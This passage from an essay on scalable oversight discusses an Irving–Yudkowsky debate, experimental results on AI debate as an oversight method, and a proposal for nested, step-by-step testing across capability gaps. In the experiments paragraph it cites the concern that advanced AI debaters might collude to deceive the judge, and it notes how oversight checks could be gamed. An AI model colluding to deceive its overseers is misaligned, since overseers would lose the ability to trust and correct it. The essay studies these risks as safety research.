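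Whether a pass is evidence about superhuman systems depends on how far one can extrapolate. Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026). Yudkowsky said he expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

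Yudkowsky's claim is partly about institutions, so a good experimental result would not settle it. A company could have a working protocol and still train on the held-back checks, raise the stopping threshold when a competitor gets ahead, or retrain until a model passes.

Irving is also less optimistic than his raised hand might suggest. In June he had told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down now, and that agreement among probably fewer than ten people would be enough to do it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, he thinks the companies' plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He and Yudkowsky therefore seem to disagree much more about whether people can solve the problem than about whether anyone has solved it.

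The experiments give some support to both Irving and Yudkowsky. In Irving's favour, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, even from a weaker judge, and in Engels and colleagues' debates, greater general ability improved judging but not debating. If both trends continued, debate would get easier to judge as models improved. In Yudkowsky's favour, all of these results come from questions whose answers people already knew. Engels and colleagues also warn that their debates assume both sides really oppose each other, and that more advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge. Trends measured with models that do not collude cannot be used to predict when collusion would start.

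Running the eight arms at several capability gaps would at least show whether the full protocol's lead over debate alone grows or shrinks as the gap widens. If the lead grows, the developer would have some reason to use the full protocol on the next, slightly stronger model, and to repeat the test there before going further. This is nested oversight, so the chance of a mistake accumulates with every step. It also works only while someone can still write test reports containing errors that they know about and the new model's judge does not.
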